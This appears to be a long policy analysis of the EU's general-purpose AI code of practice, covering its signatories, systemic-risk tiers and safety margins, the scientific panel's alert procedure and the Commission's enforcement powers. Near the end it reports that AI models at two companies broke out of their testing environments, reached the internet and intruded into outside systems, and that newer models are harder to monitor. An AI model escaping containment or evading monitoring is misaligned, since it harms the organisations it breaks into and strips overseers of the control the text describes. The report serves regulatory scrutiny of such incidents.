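An official account could settle some of the questions about how the code was written. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls for reporting on what worked and what did not, and asks which meetings should be open and how drafters should handle lobbying by very powerful companies. The people who know most about the process are bound by confidentiality for several more years.

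### What a signature changes

Unlike a harmonised standard, the code creates no presumption of compliance, although Ebers expected in 2025 that it would. A signatory can use the code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that the company has broken the Act.

The way the Commission supervises companies gives them an incentive to sign the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign, even one with an equally capable model and equally good safeguards, must report its measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its model.

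In August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The wording is Mätzler's own. Strictly, a company that has not signed must comply with the Act but does not have to follow the code's chapters.

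Signing may also reduce a company's fines, because the Commission can take commitments under the code into account when it sets them. On the day the Commission confirmed the code, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that refuses to sign forgoes these advantages but can still sell its models in the EU, so the US administration overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

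Ebers also objected that the third draft demanded more than the Act. The draft required providers to have outside experts assess a model with systemic risk before release, while Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not specify that outsiders must be involved. A code can go beyond the law if companies are free not to sign it. But the more they stand to lose by refusing, the more such a measure resembles a new legal duty that no legislator adopted.

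Lawyers have already begun to read the code as they would a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It considers each term's ordinary meaning and purpose, along with the surrounding text and related law, and applies general principles of EU law such as proportionality.

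A company can still get out of the code much more easily than out of a statute, because it can withdraw at any time and, when the code changes, choose whether to sign the new version. The AI Office also promised that, at the start, it would treat signatories that had not yet put every measure into practice as acting in good faith.

### Who signed

The first list, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, Euronews reported. By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was somewhat shorter:

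| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

A few small firms, such as Accexible, were on an April 2026 copy of the European Commission's list but not on the September one, and the Commission's page does not explain why. According to TechInformed, the first list contained no Chinese companies. Alibaba, to which Peukert presented the third draft, was not on the later list either. Meta called the code too restrictive, while xAI criticised the parts it did not sign for "overreach".

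xAI's partial signature raised a legal question. Article 56 lets providers of models *without* systemic risk limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, which the transparency and copyright chapters cover. It does not provide for the opposite choice, which xAI made. The Commission accepted the signature anyway and announced that xAI would have to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. In practice the code therefore works as three codes. A court is unlikely to examine whether Article 56 allows this, because the arrangement suits the companies and the Commission does not object.

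The companies that signed the code also help decide how it applies. They set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make its application consistent. Civil society has no equivalent body for the code, although it has seats on the Act's Advisory Forum.

### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote Article 56(6), which governs how a code of practice gets its legal effect. *Article 56* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording one after the other.

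| | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a code is adequate | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Can the Commission give a code "general validity" in the EU? | Yes, by an implementing act, with a vote by a committee of member states | No |
| Can the Commission write common rules if a code is inadequate? | Yes, by an implementing act | Yes, by an implementing act |

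Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" changes little, because the Act treats the two as the same. But in August 2025 the Board was a joint assessor, and Digital Policy Alert notes that it was to issue an assessment separate from the Commission's. The Board now only gives an opinion, which the Commission can depart from, so the national governments represented on the Board no longer share in the decision.

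The old text did not define "general validity". Nemitz and Oueslati read it to mean that the code's measures would have become the official test of compliance, even for companies that had not signed. The Commission never used the power to grant it.

Recital 41 of the amendment justifies the deletion on the ground that the code's legal effect is too limited to require formal approval. It also states that an assessment of adequacy is enough, which clears up an ambiguity. The Act let providers rely on an "approved" code, but the old article used "approve" only for the implementing act, so a critic could have argued that the 2025 code had never received the approval it needed.

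Ebers had argued that the Commission would exceed its implementing powers if it approved a code that went beyond the Act. That objection no longer applies because there is no implementing act to adopt. The code's extra measures are now harder to challenge because nobody has to follow the code, whereas the Court annulled the border patrol rules partly because they were binding on the patrols.

The deletion gives member states less say over whether a code is good enough, but it also means the Commission can do less with a code it has endorsed. Parliament's formal position is unchanged. It can question the Commission about a code but cannot block one, and it could not have vetoed the implementing act either.

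The companies' bargaining position has probably improved. In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati advised the Commission not to fear a boycott, because it could adopt the code, even a stricter version, without the companies' signatures. The Commission no longer has that option. The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. If large developers refuse to sign a stricter text, the Commission cannot extend it to them. It can examine each company's alternative measures, or it can find the code inadequate and write common rules itself. Only the common rules would have to go to a committee of national representatives for a vote.

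## Which systemic risks count and how much risk is acceptable

Article 55 of the AI Act leaves open which systemic risks providers must assess and how far they must reduce them. In the code of practice's chapter on safety and security, the drafters largely settled which risks count by naming four that every signatory must assess. They left the acceptable level of risk to the companies, each of which writes its own criteria and applies them to its own models.

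### The four specified risks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out four "specified systemic risks" in an appendix to its final chapter.

| Risk | What the provider must assess |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause or much more harmful |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
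| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

A signatory has to assess all four risks, even if it considers one far-fetched. For each risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may also influence what other countries expect of leading AI developers.

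The wording still leaves room for judgement. A model counts as a weapons risk if it "significantly" lowers the barriers for an attacker, but experts could disagree about whether saving a trained chemist two weeks of work is significant. Manipulation counts only if it is strategic and aimed at large groups or important people, so a chatbot that mistakenly gives millions of voters the wrong polling date could disrupt an election without fitting the description.

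### How a provider finds other risks

The four risks are a minimum. Signatories must also look for others, in three steps.

First, the provider lists candidate risks based on the five interests that the Act's definition protects, from public health to society as a whole. It must draw on the code's examples, which include risks to mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, animal welfare, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

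Second, it analyses the candidates. Three characteristics, all from Article 3(65), are essential: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Six others count in favour of treating a risk as systemic:

- it grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the number of people the model reaches
- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond
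- it can set off other risks
- it is hard or impossible to reverse
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm

Third, the provider decides which candidates are systemic risks, and only these go on to testing and the later stages.

Suppose a company is assessing the risk that its chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. The risk grows with the number of users, but it develops slowly and does not require a small group of malicious people. Much weaker chatbots can also cause it. Two companies may follow the same process and reach different conclusions. One may drop the risk because it is not specific to high-impact capabilities, while the other may keep it because a more capable chatbot is better at holding people's attention.

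The list of characteristics favours some harms over others. Speed, chain reactions, irreversibility and disproportionate impact fit an engineered virus or an attack on the power grid very well but fit discrimination badly, because it usually builds up through many small decisions. The drafters have good reasons to worry about sudden and irreversible harm, but someone more concerned with everyday injustice would have written a different list.

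### How discrimination left the required list

Discrimination was on the required list in the first two drafts. The first draft also included the use of models to automate AI research, which the drafters later treated as part of the risk of losing control.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present four, under varying names | Required | Required | Required | Required |
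| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Required only if the provider finds it systemic |
| Large-scale violations of privacy | Optional | Provider must consider it | Optional | Required only if the provider finds it systemic |
| Sexual images of children or of adults without consent | Open question | Provider must consider it | Optional | Required only if the provider finds it systemic |

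The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described discrimination as a risk from a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies rather than its abilities. One example was a biased model that passes its bias on to many products built on it. This created a legal difficulty because Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact *capabilities*, and a model can be biased without being especially capable.

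In the third draft, the drafters moved discrimination to an appendix of optional risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, attributes the change to this narrow reading of the Act. In a July 2025 statement, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs confirmed this reading. They called the link to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the definition, and they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it.

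The drafters' other reason, according to CDT, was that the optional risks, though serious, were "better addressed" through the Act's rules for AI systems and through other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms.

That second reason is fairly weak. As CDT points out, the Act's rules on discrimination mostly apply to high-risk systems, and a product can use a very powerful model without being high-risk. If a general chatbot steered women towards lower-paid careers, for example, the rules for recruitment software would probably not apply, because no employer would be using it to select anyone. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also be unable to remove a bias that comes from the model.

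The legal reason is stronger, though not conclusive. CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This suggests that greater capability can make discrimination worse, which may satisfy the looser reading of "specific to". The stricter reading, which excludes harms that weaker models also cause, would also cause problems for the required list, because older models can already write manipulative messages.

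### The negotiators' protest

On 25 March 2025, people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy. Fortune (2025) reported that they called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and objected that the third draft presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary". The signatories included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council. Those from Parliament belonged to four political groups, so the objection did not come from a single party.

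They argued that the drafters had confused the legal question of which models belong in the stricter class with that of which risks providers must assess. High-impact capabilities help determine whether a model belongs in the class. Once it does, they argued, its provider must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) reports that one of them, the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak, objected to a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria".

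The negotiators could point to Recital 110, which mentions discrimination and threats to democratic values. But the main narrowing criterion is in the Act itself, where Article 3(65) describes the risk, not the model, as "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The letter quoted that article's list of protected interests without those words. The negotiators may well have intended a broader rule, but no public record of their talks confirms it.

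The letter also cited the judgment on border patrols, but that precedent fits imperfectly because the code is voluntary. The political complaint is harder to dismiss, because thirteen experts had adopted a disputed reading of a central definition and the people who wrote that definition could object only by letter.

Civil society groups also protested. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, objected to the treatment of fundamental rights and sexual abuse images. The change was smaller for these images than for discrimination, because they had never been on the required list. Parliament and the Council later addressed them directly in the ninth ban.

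The final code partly addresses the critics' objections. It drops the separate list of optional risks and requires signatories to draw on discrimination, privacy and the other examples when they identify systemic risks. But a provider that considers discrimination and concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities need not assess it further. The provider must describe to the AI Office how it identifies systemic risks, though the documentation measure does not expressly require providers to give a reason for each risk they leave out.

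Others thought the list contained the wrong risks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the first draft, that effort spent on the listed categories would leave fewer resources for risks with better recent evidence. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, also cited "finite risk management resources", but to argue for a simpler code with fewer demands. Both are right that a safety team cannot study everything, so someone has to rank the harms, and the drafters ranked possible catastrophes first.

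The drafters did not have to rank the risks this way. *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice*, by the European consumer organisation BEUC, accepts that the Act constrains the code but argues that it "left ample margin" for stronger protection. The first two drafts support this, since they were written under the same Act and required providers to assess discrimination.

### From a test result to a decision

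Once a provider has identified and analysed a risk, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable. The final chapter by Samwald and colleagues divides this decision into four stages.

The company first defines risk tiers in its safety framework. A tier is a level of risk that the company describes mainly by what a model can do, such as "can guide a beginner through making a known virus". Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the current model has reached. For risks outside the specified four, the company can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

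Next, the company explains how it will use the tiers to decide what is acceptable, and why this ensures that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It also outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company may still release a model that reaches a tier if it concludes that filters, restricted access or better security reduce the risk enough.

The company then compares the evidence with its criteria and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have underestimated it, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

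Finally, the company decides whether to proceed. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then repeat the assessment.

Suppose a company's tier for biological weapons begins at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and its new model scores 52%. The company knows that its testers have missed up to 5 points of ability in the past, and it expects later improvements to add another 5. With a margin of 10 points, it treats the score as 62% and must apply the safeguards for that tier. If it decides to leave the improvements to a later assessment, it uses a margin of 5 points, treats the score as 57% and releases the model without those safeguards. If the company had started the tier at 70%, neither margin would have triggered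 the safeguards.

The same company chooses the test, where the tier starts and how large the margin is. Scientists can measure how much earlier tests underestimated a model, but not how sure the company should be before it releases one. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) calls for stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm", and the final chapter refers to the precautionary principle. Each supports accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangers, but neither specifies how many more.

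### Where the code has numbers and where it has none

The code contains some numbers. It gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests of a model. It also describes the outside attackers whom a company's security must withstand as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. But it sets no maximum for the probability of a catastrophe, the number of deaths or the amount of damage. Companies can express their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies may use different words for the same level of risk, and an outsider could not tell from the labels.

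The second draft would have made the limits clearer by requiring companies to set, for every identified risk, a tier they considered unacceptable, at least without safeguards. CDT welcomed a similar rule in the third draft because it effectively made companies draw red lines. The final version requires a company to set a tier that its model has not reached, but the company does not have to call any tier unacceptable. It can still draw a red line when it explains how it uses its tiers, but it can also plan to add safeguards at each new tier and never name a capability it would refuse to release.

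Two exceptions in the code also contain judgements about acceptable risk. A company can skip some work, such as independent testing, if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the code appeared can serve as the reference, even without a full assessment under the code, if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. These exceptions save effort on models that resemble familiar ones. They also make the risks companies were already taking in July 2025 a starting point for what is acceptable later.

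The second exception concerns theft. The code's security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. The exception measures risk by how much one model adds to the existing danger, so every powerful model that one company releases for anyone to download reduces what the code requires of other companies.

### Two companies, one kind of weapon

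OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, and both had published their own frameworks before it was final. In the spring 2025 versions, the two companies describe a similar limit quite differently.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set a threshold at the point where a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold at the point where a model could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could do without the model, using only the tools available in 2021.

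Both companies worried about the same kind of attacker, someone with some training but no real expertise, but their thresholds could give different results for the same model. A model that helped someone grow a dangerous pathogen but not spread it might cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. A model that helped only with radiological weapons could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which did not cover those weapons. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 was also fairly strict, since a new model could not look harmless merely because rival models had become equally helpful.

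OpenAI's framework allowed for competition in another way, by making the company's tolerance for risk depend partly on what the least careful competitor did. If a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements under certain conditions.

These texts do not show which company accepted more risk overall. "Significantly" and "meaningful" are both open to interpretation, and neither threshold included a maximum probability of an attack. The companies may have differed mainly in how they tested their models and how effective they expected their safeguards to be. Companies also revise these documents often, so either threshold may have changed since.

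METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a template for such frameworks in August 2025, based mainly on the code. It includes sample wording and a section on deciding what risk is acceptable. If many companies used it, outsiders could compare their frameworks more easily, but the companies would still have to choose the limits.

### How the AI Office can question a company's criteria

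A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it internally. Before putting a model on the market, it must also write a report justifying in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. In the report, it must state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision to proceed. It needs to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

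The AI Office can therefore see each company's reasoning and challenge it, for example because a tier is too vague to measure or a safety margin does not account for known weaknesses in the tests. It would have more trouble objecting that a clear and well-argued limit is too high, because neither the Act nor the code sets a lower one.

The code requires tiers and margins to be "appropriate", but its glossary does not specify how much risk that allows. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for managing systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. If all the leading companies tolerated the same high level of risk, the AI Office would have little basis in this definition to object. It could argue that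 the state of the art, which by definition goes beyond best practice, requires more, but that argument would mainly concern methods rather than the level of risk.

The AI Office could also issue guidance on what makes a risk unacceptable. It wouldn't need to change the code or ask companies to sign again, because companies that sign agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the Office. A company that objected could withdraw its signature.

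### The report on Commitment 8

The Commission published a detailed report interpreting another open part of the code, Commitment 8, on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code itself. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Its three measures require a company to allocate responsibilities, give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

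The report concentrates on the first measure, where its summary identifies the greatest need for clarification. A company must allocate four kinds of responsibility:

- oversight, which means supervising how the company manages risk
- ownership, which means managing the risks themselves
- support and monitoring, which means helping the risk owners and checking their work
- assurance, which means giving the company's supervisors an independent view of whether the system works

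The report also compares these duties with practice in other safety-critical industries. It then sets priorities for each measure and provides a detailed checklist for the first.

Parliament and the Council required companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The code's drafters inferred that someone in the company must be responsible, and the report now describes how to divide the work. Each step is a reasonable reading of the one before, but a company that consults the checklist in late 2026 is following detailed advice no legislator discussed. The report is not law, and a study the Commission publishes is not necessarily official guidance from the AI Office, but a cautious company will probably follow the report anyway.

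Most of this interpretation is technical, because experience from banks or nuclear plants can show which arrangements catch mistakes. But it can still affect how much risk a company takes. The third measure calls for a "reasoned and balanced approach to risk", and people will disagree about what is balanced. A company may also accept more risk if it makes its sales director responsible for it than if it chooses someone whose bonus does not depend on the release.

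### Applying the three questions

The three test questions for value judgements give fairly clear answers for both the list of risks and the limit on each one.

| Question | Which risks every provider must assess | How much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Would people with the same facts still disagree? | Yes, about how discrimination compares with a small chance of disaster | Yes, about what chance of disaster is worth the benefits |
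| Does the choice change who bears the harm? | Yes, people who suffer an unexamined harm or providers who pay for more tests | Yes, the public or the provider and its customers |
| Does the law settle it? | Partly, through Article 3(65) and Recital 110 | No, Article 55 sets no limit |

Part of the disagreement over the list of risks is factual or legal. Researchers can investigate whether more capable models discriminate more, and the Court of Justice could decide what "specific to" means. If the Court adopted the drafters' reading, removing discrimination from the required list would be closer to applying the law than to making a new value judgement, but the drafters would still have chosen which of the remaining risks to name.

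How much risk is acceptable is almost entirely a value judgement. The code goes further than Article 55 by requiring the company to describe and justify its choice, but this requirement does not limit how much risk the company may accept.

### Should companies set the limit?

The best argument for letting companies set the limit is that there is no agreed number to use instead. Aviation authorities can require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours because engineers have decades of data on how aircraft parts fail. No comparable data exists for models that might help someone start a pandemic. If a law allowed a one-in-a-million chance per year of this happening, a company could produce an estimate just below that figure, and the AI Office would find it very hard to show that the estimate was wrong.

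Company criteria can also provide evidence for later rules. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, record every change and the reason for it, and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. The AI Office can compare these documents across companies and check whether the forecasts came true. If several companies independently chose similar limits and kept to them, the Office would have a realistic basis for a common rule.

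The main objection is that the companies profit from the risk. Suppose a release would earn a company €1 billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing €10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is €10 billion, ten times the profit. But a company worth €500 billion can lose only about that much, so its own expected loss is €0.5 billion. The release is therefore good for the company and very bad for everyone else. Its managers might still refuse, out of decency or because they would have to live through the disaster too, but the public has no reason to rely on this when competitors face the same temptation.

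A lack of data also does not explain why the company should be the one to decide. The evidence in *Pfizer* was incomplete too, and the court still left the limit to political institutions. An authority can set a limit based on what a model can do, without estimating the probability of disaster. It could, for example, ban the release of any model that reliably guides a beginner through making a pandemic virus, whatever safeguards the company promises. Someone would still have to design a test for that ability, but the public would know where the limit was.

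One of the code's drafters had recommended a similar approach before work on it began. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who later became a vice-chair for the code, advised companies to decide how much risk they would tolerate and use that to set limits on capabilities. Because risk estimates were still unreliable, they advised companies to rely mainly on the capability limits. But they considered regulators the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is too much. The code mostly follows their advice to companies, and the AI Office could still act on their advice to regulators in guidance or in the review of the code due by July 2027.

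## The AI Office and the scientific panel in enforcement

Companies that follow the code of practice set their own limits on systemic risk, and only the Commission can act against a company whose limits are too lax. *Article 88* (reproduced on compliance-ai-h.pages.dev) gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the AI Office has "sole authority", which describes the practice well, although the power legally belongs to the Commission. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers but cannot use them themselves.

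The scientific panel has an advisory role. It can urge the AI Office to examine a model, and its members can test one on the Commission's behalf, but the Commission makes every decision that binds a company.

### The panel's tasks and rules

Under Article 68 of the Act, the panel alerts the AI Office to possible systemic risks, helps develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, and advises on which models belong in the stricter class, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). National market surveillance authorities can also ask for its help, though the AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate.

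*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the scientific panel. The Commission selects up to 60 experts after an open call. It must appoint one to three nationals of each EU country, and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation.

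During the two-year term, an expert may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The regulation sets no waiting period for people who have recently left a company. Experts must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close family members, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

These rules protect the panel from companies better than from the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run the secretariat, which proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must give its agreement before they apply. The Commission chooses which members work on each task and pays them only for tasks the AI Office requested, so an expert who prepares an alert on their own initiative is not paid.

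### The route of a qualified alert

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. Under Article 90, in the wording on ai-act-law.eu, the panel can send one if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. An alert goes through these steps:

1. One or more members decide to prepare an alert. They do not need the Commission's permission.
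2. They describe the facts and the reasons for the alert, and name a contact at the provider.
3. At least a simple majority of the panel's members, 31 out of 60, must approve it.
4. The panel sends the alert and its evidence to the AI Office through a secure interface.
5. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to request information, evaluate the model or request corrective measures. If it asks the panel for more details, the two weeks do not start until it has them.
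6. If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and three panel members advise the Commission on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert.

The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a company or a national authority's request for the panel's help, but not when it closes an alert. This is odd, since an alert needs more votes than either request. The secretariat must normally publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the list of documents to publish does not include alerts, so the public may never learn that the AI Office closed one.

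Gathering evidence for an alert could also be difficult. The panel cannot demand documents from a company, but it can ask the Commission to do so if a third of its members agree. The request must come from a rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, and the Commission appoints the rapporteurs. If the AI Office agrees to the request, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, of whom there are normally two, may see what the company sends. The other 57 members might then have to vote on an alert based largely on what these three colleagues tell them.

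The scientific panel cannot order a test, classify a model, require safeguards, take a model off the market or fine anyone, and it cannot appeal if the AI Office closes an alert. Under *Pfizer*, an authority that acts against its experts' advice must give scientific reasons, but no court has decided whether the same duty applies when the AI Office declines to act on an alert.

### The sixty experts

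The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and announced the panel on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began. Of the 60 members on the Commission's list, 49 come from the countries with reserved places, one more than the minimum, and every EU member state has at least one member. The other 11 include citizens of the United States, Britain, Canada, China and Ukraine. Most members work in academia, and the rest work for organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has long studied the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, an economist who has led the think tank The Future Society.

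At least three panel members, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, helped write the code's chapter on safety and security. They know what the drafters meant by it, but they may find it harder than an outsider to conclude that one of its measures does not work. Two others, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The rules allow this, and people who have never worked at a large developer seldom know how such companies make decisions.

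The Commission's list of the panel's areas of expertise includes capability tests, cyber offence, providers' own security and the measurement of compute. The list does not mention fundamental rights, although the panel includes law professors and the 2025 regulation provides for expertise in fundamental rights "as appropriate". The panel is therefore well equipped to judge whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but its members have no special authority on how serious that is compared with widespread discrimination.

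### What the Commission can do to a company

The Commission has been able to use its full powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demanding documents and other information | The Commission must state its purpose, the legal basis and a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Testing a model, or appointing independent experts to test it | The access must suit the aims of the evaluation |
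| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Requesting compliance or safeguards, or that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Interim measures (2026 implementing regulation) | Acting before formal proceedings, for example by blocking a release | Urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intent or negligence, and a chance for the provider to respond |

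An information request is the mildest of these measures, but a company can be fined just for giving a false or incomplete answer. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the company remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers supplied it. The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request, which may get the information sooner.

For evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to a model's source code, its parameters and the computers it runs on, at every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging that would record the tests. It can appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a further call for applicants. When it appoints any evaluator, it must consider that person's contracts with AI companies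 over at least the previous 12 months, which is stricter than the rule for joining the panel.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't require such a concern for a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Although these measures are called requests, a company that ignores one can be fined.

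It is unclear whether the Commission had the authority to create the power to impose interim measures. It did so in an implementing act, which Parliament could not veto. The Act requires the Commission to write procedural rules for evaluations and fines. Article 93 already lets the Commission request that a company restrict a model, so interim measures may just be a faster way to use an existing power. But if the Commission blocked a company from releasing a model, the company could cite the judgment on border patrols to argue that only the legislature can create such a strong power.

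The 3% limit on fines exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 7% maximum given in a Reuters report, carried in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), applies to the banned practices, not to the duties of model providers. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The company can then go to the Court of Justice, which under the European Commission's *Article 101* may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

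How often the Commission can use these powers depends on its staff. In May 2024 it planned for the AI Office to have more than 140 people, and in 2025 it reported more than 125. Both figures cover the whole Office, including units that promote AI research and the use of AI in industry, so the number of people supervising models is much smaller. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes the MEP Brando Benifei calling for more political support, resources and expertise so that the Office can act immediately.

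### The first requests

In late August 2026, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, some of them Chinese. It asked how the companies protect their models, whether they let independent outsiders test them, and how they monitor them after release. It later sent questions on transparency and copyright.

Most of these questions were routine, but OpenAI and Anthropic soon received more specific ones. During the summer, AI models at both companies had got out of their testing environments, reached the internet and broken into outside organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

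On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models do, and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

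None of this required a qualified alert, and the Commission's accounts of these meetings do not mention one. Adding questions to a request that the AI Office was already preparing is faster than finding 31 votes. But the informal route has no two-week deadline. The Commission has also not published which questions came from the panel or whether the Office left any out, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the experts' advice made.

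The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office reported on its enforcement, presented priorities for which it wanted scientific input, and invited members to suggest their own topics. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

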